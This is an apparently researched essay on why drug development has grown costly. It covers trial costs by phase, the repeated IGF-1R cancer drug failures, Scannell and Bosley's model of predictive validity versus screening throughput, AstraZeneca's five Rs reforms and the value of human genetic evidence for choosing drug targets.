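The RAND figures come from *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (2025), a study by the policy institute RAND that used monthly costs per patient to estimate the cost of developing drugs approved in 2019. The mean is far above the median because a few drugs were extremely expensive to develop. The median better describes a typical drug, but the mean is the right figure for estimating how many drugs a budget will produce.

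Differences in trial spending explain much of the gap between the highest and lowest means. DiMasi and colleagues put spending on human trials at $339.3 million per candidate, before accounting for failures and the cost of capital, while Sertkaya and colleagues put it at $117.4 million. The first study covered only large companies, and *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* suggests that large companies pay more for trials. Outsiders also cannot check the confidential records behind that study, and drug companies often defend high prices by pointing to high research costs. But Sertkaya and colleagues acknowledge that their contract figures may be too low, because their data on early trials and trials outside the United States are incomplete.

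Wouters and colleagues mostly studied small and medium-sized companies, since large ones rarely publish spending on individual drugs. The 63 drugs in their sample were only 18% of those approved from 2009 to 2018. *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs* explains that they used published success rates to account for the cost of failures. Their result therefore also depends on the disputed value of *p*.

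Dividing a company's whole research budget by its approvals gives much higher figures. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite $6.1 billion per new drug for leading companies. Such budgets also cover research on new uses of drugs already on the market, which may be valuable but doesn't add to the count of new drugs.

A Phase III trial costs an average of $53,180 per patient, including overheads, according to data from Sertkaya and colleagues. A pivotal trial, one that a regulator relies on for its decision, has an average of 630 patients and so costs about $33.5 million. An approved drug needs two or three of these trials. Cancer trials cost more per patient, at $93,145, but enrol fewer patients, so the average one costs about $27 million. The average heart drug trial enrols 1,151 patients at $33,084 each, for a total of about $38 million.

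### Which failures are the most expensive

The table combines BIO's success rates for 2011 to 2020 with the spending per candidate from Sertkaya and colleagues, excluding the cost of capital.

| Stage | Cost per candidate | Candidates per approval | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | $7.1 million | 12.7 | $90 million |
| Phase II | $21.0 million | 6.6 | $139 million |
| Phase III | $89.3 million | 1.9 | $171 million |
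| Regulatory review | $2.6 million | 1.1 | $3 million |
| Total | $120 million | | about $400 million |

Of the $400 million, $120 million goes to the drug that succeeds and $280 million to those that fail. The $280 million is probably too high, because the number of trials per candidate comes from drugs that reached an application, and companies often abandon a failing drug before running every trial in a phase.

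With Norstella's newer rates, the total rises to about $434 million. The chance of approval fell by 15% between the two periods, but the cost per approval rises by only 8% because most of the additional failures happen in Phase I, where a failure costs least.

By the same calculation, raising the Phase I success rate by ten percentage points saves $15 million per approval, while ten points in either Phase II or Phase III save about $59 million. Preclinical work costs another $11.8 million per candidate, and 68% of candidates go on to human trials. With that included, ten points save $116 million in Phase II, $91 million in Phase III and $50 million in Phase I. The Phase II rate is lower to begin with, so ten points let through a third more candidates, compared with a sixth more in Phase III.

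Paul and colleagues, most of them at the drug company Eli Lilly, built the best-known model of this kind in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). It covered drug development from the choice of target onwards and included the cost of capital, which gives early spending extra weight. In their model, raising Phase II success from 34% to 50% lowered the cost of a new drug from about $1.8 billion to $1.3 billion. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* estimates that a company moving from a median to a top-quartile Phase II rate saves $383 million per approval, while a poor rate adds $821 million. The loss can be larger than the gain because cost depends on one divided by the success rate, which rises faster as the rate falls.

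The ranking depends on comparing equal percentage-point increases in success rates. If every rate rose by the same proportion, Phase III would matter more than Phase II, because a failure there wastes everything spent on the candidate by then. But the Phase II rate has much more room to rise, and a company that finds out in Phase II that a drug doesn't work avoids spending $89 million on Phase III.

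### Sixteen drugs for one target

Drugs that share a target can fail for the same reason. The insulin-like growth factor-1 receptor, or IGF-1R, is a protein on the cell surface that passes on signals to grow and survive, so blocking it looked like a promising way to stop tumours. Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues (2023), in *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition*, reconstructed what happened when 16 companies or partnerships tried.

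Between 2003 and 2021, 16 IGF-1R drug candidates went into 183 cancer trials with about 12,400 patients, and none won approval for cancer. A commercial data firm's estimates for 129 of the trials add up to $1.63 billion. The firm had no estimates for the other 54, mostly run by universities and public institutes, so the full cost was higher. The estimates are modelled from typical costs per patient and exclude the cost of capital. Five of the drugs accounted for 84% of the patients. One of the others, teprotumumab, was later approved for an eye disease linked to the thyroid disorder Graves' disease.

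The first trial of an IGF-1R drug, Pfizer's antibody figitumumab, began in 2003, and Phase III trials followed in 2008. Pfizer gave up on the drug in 2010 after it failed to show a benefit in adult cancers. Yet the number of IGF-1R trials started each year kept rising until 2012 and fell sharply only from 2013.

Part of the delay was probably unavoidable. Companies had started their programmes in parallel, so by the time Pfizer's results arrived, its rivals had already made their drugs, tested them in animals and planned their trials. Each company could also argue that its drug or trial was different. According to *The IGF signalling pathway in Wilms tumours*, a review from the period, Merck continued with its antibody dalotuzumab and looked for biomarkers to identify the patients who would benefit. Astellas's drug also blocked the closely related insulin receptor, which tumours might use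 to escape a drug that blocked only IGF-1R.

According to *The Role of the Insulin/IGF System in Cancer*, several specialists still considered IGF-1R a good target and blamed the early failures on poor trial design, especially the lack of biomarkers and badly chosen drug combinations. But Jentzsch and colleagues cite a 2012 review suggesting that most of the trials did use biomarkers. Laboratory work had also identified possible markers for colon cancers that would respond to one of the drugs, BMS-754807, but its colon cancer trial still failed. Each explanation for a failure gave researchers a reason to run another trial, and it took years to find out that the explanation did not help.

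Expectations and competition may have mattered too. Trastuzumab, an antibody against a different growth receptor, had been a great success in breast cancer. Jentzsch and colleagues also suspect a herd instinct among managers who needed new drugs and saw rivals moving ahead. The pattern is consistent with this, but they have no internal company records to confirm it.

They mainly argue that the animal data should have been a warning. They collected 62 published results from experiments in which researchers gave one of the drugs to mice carrying tumours, usually human ones. In half of the results, the drug reduced tumour growth by less than 50% compared with untreated tumours. In many experiments, researchers began treatment before the tumours were well established, which made it easier for the drugs to work. In most, they did not check whether tumours grew back afterwards, but tumours did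 grow back in some of the experiments where they checked.

The warning was less clear at the time than in hindsight. Only three of the 35 publications listed in the paper appeared before 2008, when the Phase III trials began. Of the five results in those three, four showed growth inhibition above 50%. Most of the weak results came out when the trials were already under way. The companies may have had worse unpublished results, and the early data would also have looked worse under a stricter standard, such as tumours disappearing and not returning. Scannell and Hickman, who wrote the paper with two others, had argued for better laboratory models before, so the conclusion was not new to them.

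If each cancer drug has an independent 5% chance of approval, 16 drugs will all fail 44% of the time, so sixteen failures are not surprising in themselves. But the chances here were not independent, because all 16 drugs relied on the idea that blocking IGF-1R would hold back tumours in patients. The first few large trials tested that idea. Later trials cost about as much, but each added less information. The industry would have learned much more for a similar amount of money by testing 16 drugs against 16 different targets.

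The industry had plenty of molecules that blocked IGF-1R, so more candidates would not have helped. It needed a cheaper way to find out whether blocking the receptor helped patients, or at least a quicker way to share the answer.

### How much perfect foresight would save

If a company knew in advance which candidates would win approval, it would save the $280 million that goes to failures in human trials and spend only the $120 million for the drug that succeeds. The same trial budget would then yield about 3.4 times as many drugs. With preclinical work included, the cost per approval would fall from about $620 million to $130 million. Even after this nearly fivefold improvement, approvals per dollar would be about one-twentieth of the 1950 level.

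About three-quarters of the remaining $120 million is for Phase III. Foresight would not shrink these trials, because the company would still have to demonstrate the drug's benefit to others. It also would not shorten a drug's clinical development, which took ten years in 2025. But patients would get a treatment sooner if the first candidate for a disease succeeded, because they would not have to wait for a second or third attempt.

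## High-throughput screening and the value of a predictive test

From the mid-1980s, drug companies made preclinical tests far faster and cheaper, mainly by replacing sick animals with isolated proteins, yet success rates in human trials did not rise. Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model that helps explain why. In their model, testing ten times as many candidates often helps less than a barely noticeable improvement in how well the test predicts results in patients.

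### From sick animals to isolated proteins

In the early twentieth century, researchers tested compounds directly on animals that had the disease they wanted to treat. Paul Ehrlich and colleagues made 900 compounds and tried them on rabbits with syphilis, according to *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans*, a review of screening methods. Compound 606 became the drug Salvarsan, which came into general use in 1910. In 1932 Gerhard Domagk found a dye that protected mice from a streptococcal infection, and a chemical relative became Prontosil, an early antibacterial drug. The dye had no effect on bacteria in a dish, because the body first has to convert it into its active form.

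Ratti and Trist (2001) describe the drawbacks of animal tests. A compound could act well on the right protein and still fail because the animal did not absorb it, broke it down too fast or kept it out of the brain. When a compound did work, researchers often did not know how. Companies also had too few different compounds to try.

Biologists then learned to clone genes and make the corresponding proteins in quantity. *Epigenetic assays for chemical biology and drug discovery* explains that this let companies test compounds on the protein alone. In high-throughput screening, machines run such tests on large collections of compounds, using plastic plates with up to 1,536 wells. *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* (2007) reports that Pfizer started in 1986 with 800 compounds a week. Modern systems test 100,000 to a million a day, according to *From Ocean to Medicine*, a review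 of drugs from marine bacteria.

Chemists meanwhile developed combinatorial chemistry, in which they join sets of building blocks in many combinations to make large families of compounds at once. By 1996 this had shifted the bottleneck from making compounds, which had always been the slow step, to testing them, according to one of the *Abstracts of papers presented at the ISLAR*, a laboratory automation conference.

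Scannell and Bosley list the gains in these and related tools.

| Activity | Reported gain | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules made per chemist per year | perhaps 800 times more | 1980s and 1990s |
| Testing a compound library against a protein | ten times cheaper | since the mid-1990s |
| DNA sequencing | over a billion times faster | since the 1970s |
| Working out a protein's structure with X-rays | at least 1,000 times fewer hours | over about 50 years |

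Many early combinatorial compounds were impure or contained reactive or toxic chemical groups, according to European Pharmaceutical Review, and companies later adopted rules to keep such compounds out of their collections.

### More compounds, no antibiotics

The contrast between the old and new methods is starkest in the search for antibacterial drugs. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) compares Domagk's tests of a few hundred dyes with the screens that companies ran in the late 1990s and early 2000s. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screens, each with up to 500,000 compounds, against proteins that bacteria need to survive. It found five promising starting points but no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens on 60 targets, and none produced a credible candidate.

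The main problem was probably getting the compounds into the bacteria. Many compounds that blocked the isolated protein could not cross the cell's outer barriers, or the bacterium pumped them out. Bacteria may also have needed some of the target proteins in a laboratory dish but not in an infected patient. Domagk's tests in mice checked for all of this at once, since a compound that cured a mouse must have reached the bacteria and harmed them inside the animal.

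The comparison is not entirely fair to the newer method. Modern collections contained few compounds with the properties that antibacterial drugs need, and the companies wanted drugs that work against many kinds of bacteria, which is harder than treating streptococcus alone. According to the 2022 paper, however, Domagk had little chemistry to choose from either, and companies used tests like his to find many broad-spectrum antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s. But those discoveries may have used up the easiest compounds, so the test was not the only thing that had changed by the 1990s.

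### How the model works

Scannell and Bosley give each candidate two numbers. *Y* is its score on a laboratory test, and *R* is how well it would do in patients, which nobody knows before the trial. Both are expressed in standard deviations from the average. Each candidate is a point on a graph, with *Y* on the horizontal axis and *R* on the vertical. They assume that the points follow a bivariate normal distribution, so each number follows a bell curve and the points form an oval cloud, densest in the middle.

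The correlation between *Y* and *R*, written *ρ*, is the test's predictive validity. At *ρ* = 1 the points lie on a straight line and the test ranks candidates perfectly. At *ρ* = 0 the points form a round cloud, and a high score does not help predict the result in patients.

The company sets a decision threshold on *Y* and advances only the candidates that score above it. A stricter threshold requires more testing. If only the top thousandth pass, the company has to test about 1,000 candidates to find one. In the model, strictness and throughput (the number of candidates tested) are therefore the same quantity.

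A reference threshold on *R* marks how good a drug must be to win approval. If the regulator becomes stricter or existing drugs improve, this threshold rises and good candidates become rarer.

The main result is the positive predictive value, the share of passing candidates that are good enough:

positive predictive value = P(*Y* and *R* both above their thresholds) ÷ P(*Y* above its threshold)

If the passing candidates go straight into human trials, and the trials give correct results, this equals *p*, the share of tested candidates that are approved.

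Each test in a chain multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by its true positive rate (the share of good candidates that pass) divided by its false positive rate (the share of bad ones that pass). Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and a test passes half of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. The ratio rises by a factor of 50, so about 1 in 21 of the candidates that pass is good.

### The best of 100 and the best of 10,000

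A small calculation shows why the correlation matters so much. Suppose a company tests *n* candidates and takes the one with the highest score. Under the model's assumptions,

expected true quality of the winner = *ρ* × expected highest score among *n* candidates

The highest score grows very slowly with *n*. The best of 100 candidates scores about 2.51 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 scores about 3.85. The last column of the table gives the chance that the top scorer is truly among the best 0.1% of all candidates.

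| Candidates tested | Correlation | Expected true quality of the winner | Chance of being in the top thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.16 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 3.0% |

Testing a hundred times as many candidates makes the winner about 50% better, while doubling the correlation makes it twice as good. With a correlation of 0.3, the company would have to test about two million candidates to match the result in the last row.

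The 2022 paper applies the same formula to antibiotics, assuming that Domagk's tests had a correlation of 0.8 with results in patients and the later screens one of 0.2. The compound that scored best out of 200 in Domagk's tests would then be about 2.2 standard deviations above average in patients, and the best scorer out of ten million in the later screens only about 1.1. Nobody measured either correlation, so the calculation shows only that the explanation could be correct.

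### Quality against quantity

Scannell and Bosley varied the correlation, the throughput and the rarity of good candidates. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the positive predictive value more than testing ten times as many candidates did. In an example from the 2022 paper, one candidate in 1,000 is good and the company takes forward the top one in 10,000. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 then doubles the positive predictive value from 5% to 10%. The company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates to get the same improvement from throughput.

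These results apply only when good candidates are rare, at most about one in ten. They are therefore useful for choosing which candidates to put into trials, but much less relevant to late trials, where half the candidates may be good.

Throughput still helps when the test is good, and Scannell told Lubroth that the best option is to have both quality and quantity. Scannell and Singh (2025) write in *The predictive validity crisis* that some early AI companies chose laboratory models because they suited machine learning, even though the models captured human disease poorly. Software that searches such a model faster mostly finds more candidates that will fail.

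Companies normally use several tests in a row, but adding tests does not easily make up for poor ones. Scannell and Bosley considered a case in which one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top-scoring tenth.

| Tests in a row | Correlation of each test with the result in patients | Candidates screened per good one found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |

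One candidate in ten is good, so a perfect test would need ten candidates to find a good one. The single test at 0.9 finds about 71% of the good candidates, while the three tests at 0.6 together find only 14%, because each of the three wrongly rejects some. Candidates that pass the single test are also more likely to be good.

In this example the tests correlate with each other as strongly as they do with the result in patients. A second test adds more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it mostly repeats the first test and correlates only weakly with the result in patients, it can lower the share of good candidates among those that pass. A new laboratory model that agrees with an old one is therefore not necessarily valid, since both may be wrong for the same reason. Scannell told Lubroth that he had joined the founders of Etheros, a biotech company, because its compounds had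 protected nerve cells in 12 blinded studies in macaques, pigs, rats and mice, in conditions ranging from spinal damage to normal ageing. These models may all be poor, but they are unlikely to fail in the same way. The argument follows from the mathematics, though Scannell also has a financial interest in it.

### Do good models retire themselves?

Scannell and Bosley also used the model to explain Eroom's law. They suggest that laboratory models which predict well lead to good drugs, and once those drugs become cheap generics, companies have little reason to use the models again. Researchers keep using models that predict badly because those models have produced no cure and nothing better is available. The average predictive validity of the models in use would then fall over time, even if no single model got worse.

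Laboratory models of stomach acid secretion, for example, led to two classes of very effective drugs, after which there was little need for more. Cancer cell lines, by contrast, have stayed in use for decades despite high failure rates.

The average could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to success. Companies chose isolated proteins over infected mice because the proteins were faster and cheaper to test, although the mice had worked. Researchers also lost their most predictive test when they could no longer freely try new substances on patients. Scannell and Singh point out that researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and watching what happened.

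*The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (2011) offers some indirect support. It analysed research on more than 28,000 compounds since 1990 and linked the fall in productivity to a shift of investment towards diseases that lack good treatments, where the risk of failure is high. One would expect this pattern whether the good models had fallen out of use or the remaining diseases were simply harder to treat. Scannell and Bosley criticise the low-hanging fruit explanation but accept that their hypothesis resembles it, with predictive models as the fruit that earlier generations picked.

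A higher standard for new drugs would produce the same pattern. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, if only the best one in 1,000 candidates counts as good, 10% of those that pass the test are good. If better existing drugs raise the standard to the best one in 10,000, the figure falls to about 2% with the same test. A falling success rate therefore does not by itself show that tests got worse.

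The hypothesis also leaves much of Eroom's law unexplained. Worse tests lower *p*, but most of the decline came from the rise in *c*, the cost of testing a candidate in people. Declining validity can explain why making 800 times as many molecules did not raise the success rate. It can explain the rise in trial costs only indirectly, for example if companies moved to diseases that have poor models and also need longer trials.

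### Can anyone measure predictive validity?

The model depends on the correlation between a drug candidate's laboratory results and its effects in patients. Companies almost never know this correlation, because candidates that fail the laboratory tests never reach patients. Even if researchers could try those candidates in people, they would need hundreds of them to distinguish a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 with confidence. In disease areas with many approved drugs, they can check a laboratory test against drugs whose effects in patients they already know, but a better test is least needed in those areas.

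Scannell and colleagues reply in the 2022 paper that companies already rely on beliefs about validity whenever they choose a test, so even a rough estimate is an improvement. They recommend that experts give a number and a range, such as 0.7 with a 90% chance of lying between 0.4 and 0.8, because a rating of "4 out of 5" can mean different things to different people. They also propose a checklist that asks

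- how closely the model resembles the human disease,
- whether the doses and measurements match those of the planned trial,
- how carefully researchers ran the experiments,
- for which patients and treatments the model's results should hold.

They estimate that an expert would need several weeks to adapt a detailed version of such a checklist to Alzheimer's disease, and another week or two for each rodent model.

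By 2007, stroke researchers had reported some benefit in animals for at least 883 candidate treatments and had tested 97 of them in people. Only aspirin and a drug that dissolves clots clearly worked. In studies of one failed drug, tirilazad, researchers typically treated the animals ten minutes after the stroke, while patients in the trials typically got the drug after five hours. The checklist might have caught this mismatch, which could be seen before the trials by comparing the two protocols. The stroke models were live animals, so returning to animal testing would not by itself make tests predictive.

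However, explaining past failures is easier than predicting new ones, and nobody has yet shown that a high checklist score reliably identifies the better model. The 2022 paper recommends checking this by designing a checklist with one set of old projects and testing it on another. Companies have little to check so far, since a review of 28 documents prepared for doctors running first human trials found that fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model.

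### Other limits of the model

Real candidates may not follow a normal distribution. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and got results that were often similar but sometimes different. The distribution's shape matters most at the extremes, where companies look for drugs. If the highest scores in a screen come mainly from compounds that interfere with the measurement, testing more candidates will help even less than the model predicts. But if a few candidates are exceptionally good and score just as well, a larger search will help more than predicted.

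The pool of candidates is also fixed in the model. In practice, chemists pick the best compound from a library and then alter it repeatedly in response to test results. Scannell and Bosley acknowledge that the starting share of good candidates matters but leave it to others to study. Since the odds multiply, a method that doubled this share would roughly double the odds at every later step, even with the same tests. Better chemistry or AI design could therefore help in a way that their comparison of throughput and validity leaves out.

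The newer methods have had successes. *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research* (2011) rejects the charge that screening lowered the industry's productivity and calls screening a proven tool for finding new types of compound. Drugs aimed at a single protein have transformed the treatment of some cancers, including one form of leukaemia. *Zebrafish small molecule screens* also credits this target-based approach with many new treatments, but reports that it produced fewer first-in-class drugs than tests on whole cells or animals, despite receiving most of the attention and money for two decades.

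These successes are compatible with the model, because a test on a single protein can predict well if that protein drives the disease. Scannell and Bosley write that simplified models are not necessarily bad, but that good ones have been hard to make. The 2022 paper gives hepatitis C as an example. The virus barely grew in laboratory cells, but in 1999 researchers created replicons, shortened copies of its genetic material that multiply inside cells. Replicons cannot produce a complete virus, but they reproduce the part of its life cycle that the drugs needed to block. High-throughput screening became valuable once companies had this test. They used it to test compounds at high speed and to improve the best ones, and the resulting drugs cure most patients quickly.

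Cystic fibrosis is a similar case, caused by a defect in a single channel that carries chloride in and out of cells. Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis* reports that Vertex looked for drugs that restored the channel in cells from patients. The same channel controls the salt in sweat, so the company could see within days whether a drug was working in a patient, and the change in sweat predicted later improvements in lung function. These cases support the view that a better test can make progress possible in a field, but both diseases have an unusually simple cause. An equally good test for depression or Alzheimer's may be much harder to build.

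### What a better test is worth

The 2022 paper also estimated the monetary value of better prediction. It treated everything a company does before Phase I as one large test and used the costs from Paul and colleagues' 2010 model of drug development. Raising the correlation of this combined test from 0.5 to 0.6 was worth almost as much as doubling the profit from every approved drug. Such improvements were worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate entering Phase I. These figures depend on all the model's assumptions, and several of the paper's authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Scannell's consulting firm, for instance, has clients that sell laboratory models.

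Investors normally use a method that cannot register this value. They multiply the expected reward by the chance of passing every stage, then subtract the cost of each stage weighted by the chance of reaching it. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, object that the chance of passing a stage mixes correct decisions with mistakes:

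chance of passing = (chance the drug is good × true positive rate) + (chance it is bad × false positive rate)

Suppose a drug has a 20% chance of being good. One trial passes 40% of good drugs and 40% of bad ones. Another passes 80% of good drugs and 30% of bad ones. A drug that passes the first trial still has a 20% chance of being good, while one that passes the second has a 40% chance. The usual method values the two trials equally if they cost the same, because the drug has a 40% chance of passing either one.

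Mellnik and Scannell call their alternative tripartite because it separates the result observed in a trial, the true effect the trial is meant to measure, and the drug's real capacity to succeed. Enrolling more patients brings the observed result closer to the true effect, but this does not help if the true effect has little to do with success, for example because the trial measures the wrong outcome. Predictive validity is the correlation between the true effect and the capacity to succeed.

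In one example of the method, a drug starts with a 5% chance of earning a worthwhile return. If the correlations rise from 0.5 in preclinical tests to 0.8 in Phase III, that chance increases to 6% after the preclinical stage, 11% after Phase I, 24% after Phase II and 38% after approval. If all the correlations were zero, the drug would be just as likely to pass each stage, but its chance of a worthwhile return would stay at 5%. The numbers were chosen to match typical pass rates, so the example is an illustration and not a measurement of real trials.

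Some improvements in validity are worth more than others. In a single-stage example, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the chance of a worthwhile return by 18%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increased it by only 1.5%. This example differs from the earlier results because its test is lenient. It passes 39% of candidates when only about 2% are good enough, so even with a perfect test, about 94% of those that pass would be bad. A highly predictive test is worth most to a company that can reject nearly all its candidates. If one candidate in 1,000 is good and only the top one in 10,000 passes, the same improvement from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the share of good ones among those that pass from about 55% to about 84%.

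Mellnik and Scannell think the usual method is one reason investors spend too little on better tests. Their alternative would help only if companies had honest estimates of validity to use in it. Scannell told Lubroth that scientists often know their models well but rarely call them poor, because they fear managers would then cancel their programmes.

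## AstraZeneca and human genetics: choosing better before the trial

In 2011 the drug company AstraZeneca completed a review of its recent projects, in which many teams admitted they had little confidence in their target. The company had done badly even by the industry's standards, spending $38.2 billion on research in ten years and launching four new drugs, according to a Forbes estimate reported by BioPharma Dive. It then took on far fewer projects and asked for stronger evidence for each, and its reported success rate rose from 4% to 19%. Some of the new evidence came from human genetics. Larger studies suggest that drugs with genetic evidence for their target succeed more than twice as often as others.

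### What the failed projects had in common

The review covered 142 projects from 2005 to 2010, all for small molecules, the conventional kind of drug that chemists make. BioPharma Dive compares the company's success rates with those of the industry. The last row is the product of the success rates for the three phases.

| Phase | AstraZeneca, 2005–2010 | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 59% | 48% |
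| Phase II | 15% | 29% |
| Phase III | 60% | 67% |
| All three | 5.3% | 9.3% |

AstraZeneca's candidates passed Phase I more often than average but Phase II only half as often. The good Phase I results were probably part of the problem, because they let weak candidates reach a more expensive stage. Roland and Baker's *A New Look at R&D Productivity* compares two imaginary companies that both get 10% of their candidates through human trials. The company whose candidates tend to fail early spends $2.9 billion per approval, compared with $3.5 billion for the one whose candidates tend to fail late.

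Safety problems caused 62% of the failures in Phase I, while lack of efficacy was the main cause in Phase II. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports that in 40% of the projects closed for lack of efficacy, the team said it had lacked clear data linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. Even in the later part of Phase II, over 40% of teams reported low confidence in their target. Of the Phase II projects whose target had a known genetic link to the disease in humans, only 27% had failed.

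These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A project that had not failed by the time of the review could still fail later. If teams answered after they knew the outcome, those whose drug had failed may also have remembered more doubts than they had at the time.

The teams had gone ahead anyway partly because managers judged them by the number of compounds in active testing, which rewarded them for advancing anything that met the minimum standard. It also encouraged them to develop back-up molecules, which are meant to replace the main candidate if it fails but were often only minor variations on it. One project had seven back-ups, and all failed because of the same toxic effect in preclinical tests. Mene Pangalos, who joined as a research head in 2010, says commercial pressure made things worse. In pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D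 head*, he describes sales departments asking for a drug to be tested in a different disease to make it a $2 billion product, after which the trial often used the wrong dosing schedule or the wrong patients.

### The five Rs

AstraZeneca responded with a checklist of five questions that every project team has to answer. The table combines the definitions in a company brochure, AstraZeneca (2021), with the fuller ones in *Clinical protein science in translational medicine targeting malignant melanoma*.

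| | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| Right target | Strong evidence links the target to the disease. |
| Right tissue | Enough of the drug reaches the intended tissue and has the right effect there, and the team understands how the body absorbs and removes it. |
| Right safety | There is a clear margin between the useful dose and the harmful one, and the team knows about other risks, such as damage to DNA. It tests for these as far as possible in systems based on human biology before the first trial. |
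| Right patient | The team has identified the patients who are likely to benefit most. |
| Right commercial potential | The drug offers something new to a patient group with a real need, and the group is large enough. |

The second question matters because two kinds of failure look the same in a trial. If a drug does nothing for patients, the target may be wrong, or too little of the drug may have reached it. A team that has measured the drug's effect in the tissue can tell which, and a failed trial then at least rules out the target.

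The fourth question also seems to matter in practice. Senchaudhuri's *Maximizing Preclinical Knowledge for Optimal R&D*, an article from a company that sells trial software, reports that trials succeeded 62% of the time when they selected patients in advance and 44% when they didn't. But teams can only select patients in advance when they already understand the disease fairly well, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

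In early development, the company now gives scientific potential priority over sales forecasts, which are very uncertain at that stage anyway. This reduces the risk that the fifth question will bring back the commercial pressure that Pangalos complained about.

### From 4% to 19%

AstraZeneca measures success from candidate nomination, when it picks a molecule to take into human trials, to the completion of Phase III. By this measure, its success rate rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The industry average fell from 6% to 4% over the same period, according to Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca’s outgoing R&D chief Mene Pangalos reflects on a 14-year R&D turnaround*. The company's 2021 brochure still quoted the 19% figure.

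BioPharma Dive gives a lower starting rate of 2%, but for drugs reaching the market rather than completing Phase III. Regulators do not reject half the drugs that complete Phase III, so the gap probably also reflects different counting methods.

The number of projects fell sharply over the same period.

| | 2005–2010 | 2012–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 287 | 76 |
| Projects per year | 48 | 15 |
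| Share that were back-ups | 28% | under 7% |
| High-throughput screens per year | 45 | 20 |
| Success rate to end of Phase III | 4% | 19% |
| Implied successes per year | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The counts of projects and screens come from Senchaudhuri, and the last row is projects per year multiplied by the success rate. If these rates hold, AstraZeneca can expect more drugs to complete Phase III than before, even with about a third as many projects.

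The 19% must combine the results of different drugs that were in different phases from 2012 to 2016, though, because hardly any of the candidates chosen in those years could have completed Phase III by the end of 2016. The company had chosen many of the drugs in later phases before it adopted the five Rs. The two periods also leave out 2011. If AstraZeneca closed its weakest projects that year, their failures count in neither period, and the second period began with a stronger set of drugs.

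### Was it the five Rs?

AstraZeneca had no control group for its change in methods, which followed an unusually bad period. A company with very bad results will usually do better afterwards even if it changes nothing. Roland and Baker describe two similar recoveries. Pfizer's success rate from Phase I to approval rose from 2% to about 20% in ten years, and Eli Lilly's Phase III success rate rose from 17% in 2005–2010 to 78% in 2014–2018. Roland and Baker also found that the cost per approval at 14 large companies often rose or fell sharply from one five-year period to the next.

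Pfizer and Lilly had made much the same changes as AstraZeneca. Both paid more attention to the biology of the target, and Lilly also pursued fewer candidates of higher quality, so their recoveries could also be evidence that the approach works. Pfizer's gain came mostly in Phase II, and its Phase III success rate did not fall, as it would have if the company had simply let more weak drugs through Phase II. But Roland and Baker picked these companies because they had improved. A fair test would also have to include companies that made the same changes and did not improve.

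BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) raises a different objection, that AstraZeneca's figures cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug. A company can raise its success rate by choosing safer projects, and patients gain little if the new drugs resemble existing ones.

Even if the improvement is real, it is hard to say which of the changes caused it. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) points out that AstraZeneca changed its target validation, safety tests, patient selection and laboratory models at the same time. Scannell and Singh reasonably interpret all of these as ways to raise predictive validity, but nobody measured AstraZeneca's predictive validity before or after the changes.

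### Natural variants as experiments

Genetic evidence is easier to study separately, because researchers can check it for thousands of drugs at many companies. In a drug trial, researchers change the activity of a target in some people and compare them with others. Genetic variants, which are small differences in a gene, allow a similar comparison because some people are born with one that makes the target less active for life. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so carriers of the variant should not differ much from other people in diet, income or smoking. If carriers get a disease less often, a drug that blocks the target may well prevent it too.

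The standard example is PCSK9, a protein that reduces the liver's ability to remove LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, from the blood. In 2003 researchers found families with very high cholesterol whose variants of the PCSK9 gene made the protein overactive. Others then looked for people with the opposite defect. In a study that followed Americans for 15 years, Black participants with a variant that disabled one copy of the gene had 28% less LDL cholesterol than other Black participants and 88% less coronary heart disease. The study had fewer than 100 carriers, so the second figure is imprecise. Researchers also found a healthy woman with no working copy, which suggested that a drug could block the protein almost completely without serious harm.

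The FDA approved two antibodies against PCSK9 in 2015. One of them lowered LDL cholesterol by 59% in a trial of 27,564 patients, but reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by only 15% over about two years. The drug lowered cholesterol twice as much as the variant did but prevented far less disease, probably because the patients had already lived with high cholesterol for decades. Researchers could correctly predict from the genetic evidence that blocking PCSK9 would help, but not how much a few years of treatment would achieve.

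### How much genetic support helps

PCSK9 is an unusually clear success, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls it an outlier. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) looked at drug development as a whole. They used a commercial database to identify 29,476 drug programmes, each a pairing of a target and a disease that companies had worked on since 2000. They also took 81,939 pairs of a gene and a trait, such as a disease or a cholesterol level, from genetic studies. They counted a programme as having genetic support if its target matched the gene in one of these pairs and its disease closely matched the trait, which was true of 2,166 programmes, or 7.3%.

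They then calculated

relative success = (share of supported programmes that succeed) ÷ (share of unsupported programmes that succeed)

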